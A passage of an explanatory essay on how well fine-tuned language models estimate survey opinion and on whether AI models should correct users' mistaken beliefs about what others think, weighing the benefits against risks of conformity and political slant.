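| A random sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Across the four models, fine-tuning reduced the error by 32% to 42% compared with the best prompt. (The paper's summary gives a maximum of 46%, which doesn't match its table.) Fine-tuning also nearly eliminated a difference in error between the parties. Llama 2 7B's error fell from 0.196 to 0.105 for Republicans and from 0.172 to 0.099 for Democrats. The model improved about as much on age groups that were not in its training data.

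This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for warning a model about stereotypes, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning would make ChatGPT or Claude more accurate. The four models had no post-training. When Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2, it improved a great deal but did noticeably worse on the General Social Survey than the version without post-training. The study also mostly measured the probability the models gave each answer, and other researchers have found that models do better when they state percentages. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing a problem that doesn't affect users who ask for a percentage.

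Fine-tuning also can't teach a model how opinions change afterward. In 2022, 51% of Democrats told Pew that the world would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change. By 2026, the share was 69%. A model trained only on the earlier survey would need to look up the new one.

### Correcting users who haven't asked

Suppose a user asks for help improving the prose of an article that begins, "Republicans all oppose climate action, so there is no point in talking to them." The user has not asked for polling data.

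The case for correcting the claim is that the article's advice depends on it. An assistant that improves the wording but leaves the error helps the user give up on people who might agree with them, and passes the mistake on to every reader. OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", and a user who cares about the climate would presumably want to know about the 54%. An assistant that waits to be asked won't reach the people who most need correcting, because someone who is sure what Republicans think has no reason to ask. The Saudi husbands had not asked what their neighbours thought either, but seeing the figures led some of them to act differently. Developers already expect assistants to deal with some mistakes of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the Model Spec in August 2026 clarified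 how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

The argument against telling users what most people think is that it can influence them without giving them a reason to change their minds. In Saudi Arabia, learning the majority view probably freed men to do what they already wanted, but the same pressure can silence someone whose unpopular view is right. A user who opposes regulating carbon dioxide and learns that 77% of registered voters support regulation has learned nothing about whether it is a good policy, but may become less willing to argue against it. Even true figures can make behaviour worse, as with the Californian households that increased their electricity use.

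A mistaken assistant could also do far more damage than a mistaken person, because ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. If a columnist misjudges public opinion, another columnist can contradict him, but different companies' models often make the same errors. If assistants regularly understated support for a policy, its supporters might keep quiet, which would make the low estimate look accurate.

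Accuracy alone wouldn't settle the objection, because an assistant must also choose which claims to correct. If it always told Democrats when they exaggerated Republicans' opposition to climate policy but never told Republicans when they exaggerated Democrats' hostility to the police, every correction could be true and users would still get a slanted picture.

Supporters of correction can reply that people already hear claims about what everyone thinks from politicians, news outlets and friends, and that many of those claims are wrong. They can argue that the risk of misreporting is a reason for assistants to check the figures rather than stay silent. It is also unclear how much influence assistants have on beliefs about global warming. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that only 24% of registered voters trust AI chatbots as a source of information about it, which limits both the harm a wrong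 figure could do and the benefit of a correct one.

No study appears to have tested whether corrections that users didn't ask for make them better informed or more conformist. Until one does, a sensible compromise is to correct users' mistaken claims about what other people think, but not to use majority opinion to argue against users' own views. If the user writes "Republicans all oppose climate action", the assistant can mention the survey in one sentence and leave the user to decide what to do with the article. If the user writes "I oppose regulating carbon dioxide", the assistant has no reason to bring up the 77% unless the user asks.

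Before correcting a user, the assistant should also have a survey to cite, and the user's claim should be off by more than the assistant's own likely error. "Republicans all oppose climate action" easily meets that standard, because it would be false even if the 54% were 20 points too high. "Most Republicans oppose climate action" does not, because whether it is true depends on what counts as action. Developers could check for political slant by putting equally false claims about each party into ordinary writing tasks and comparing how often the assistant corrects them.
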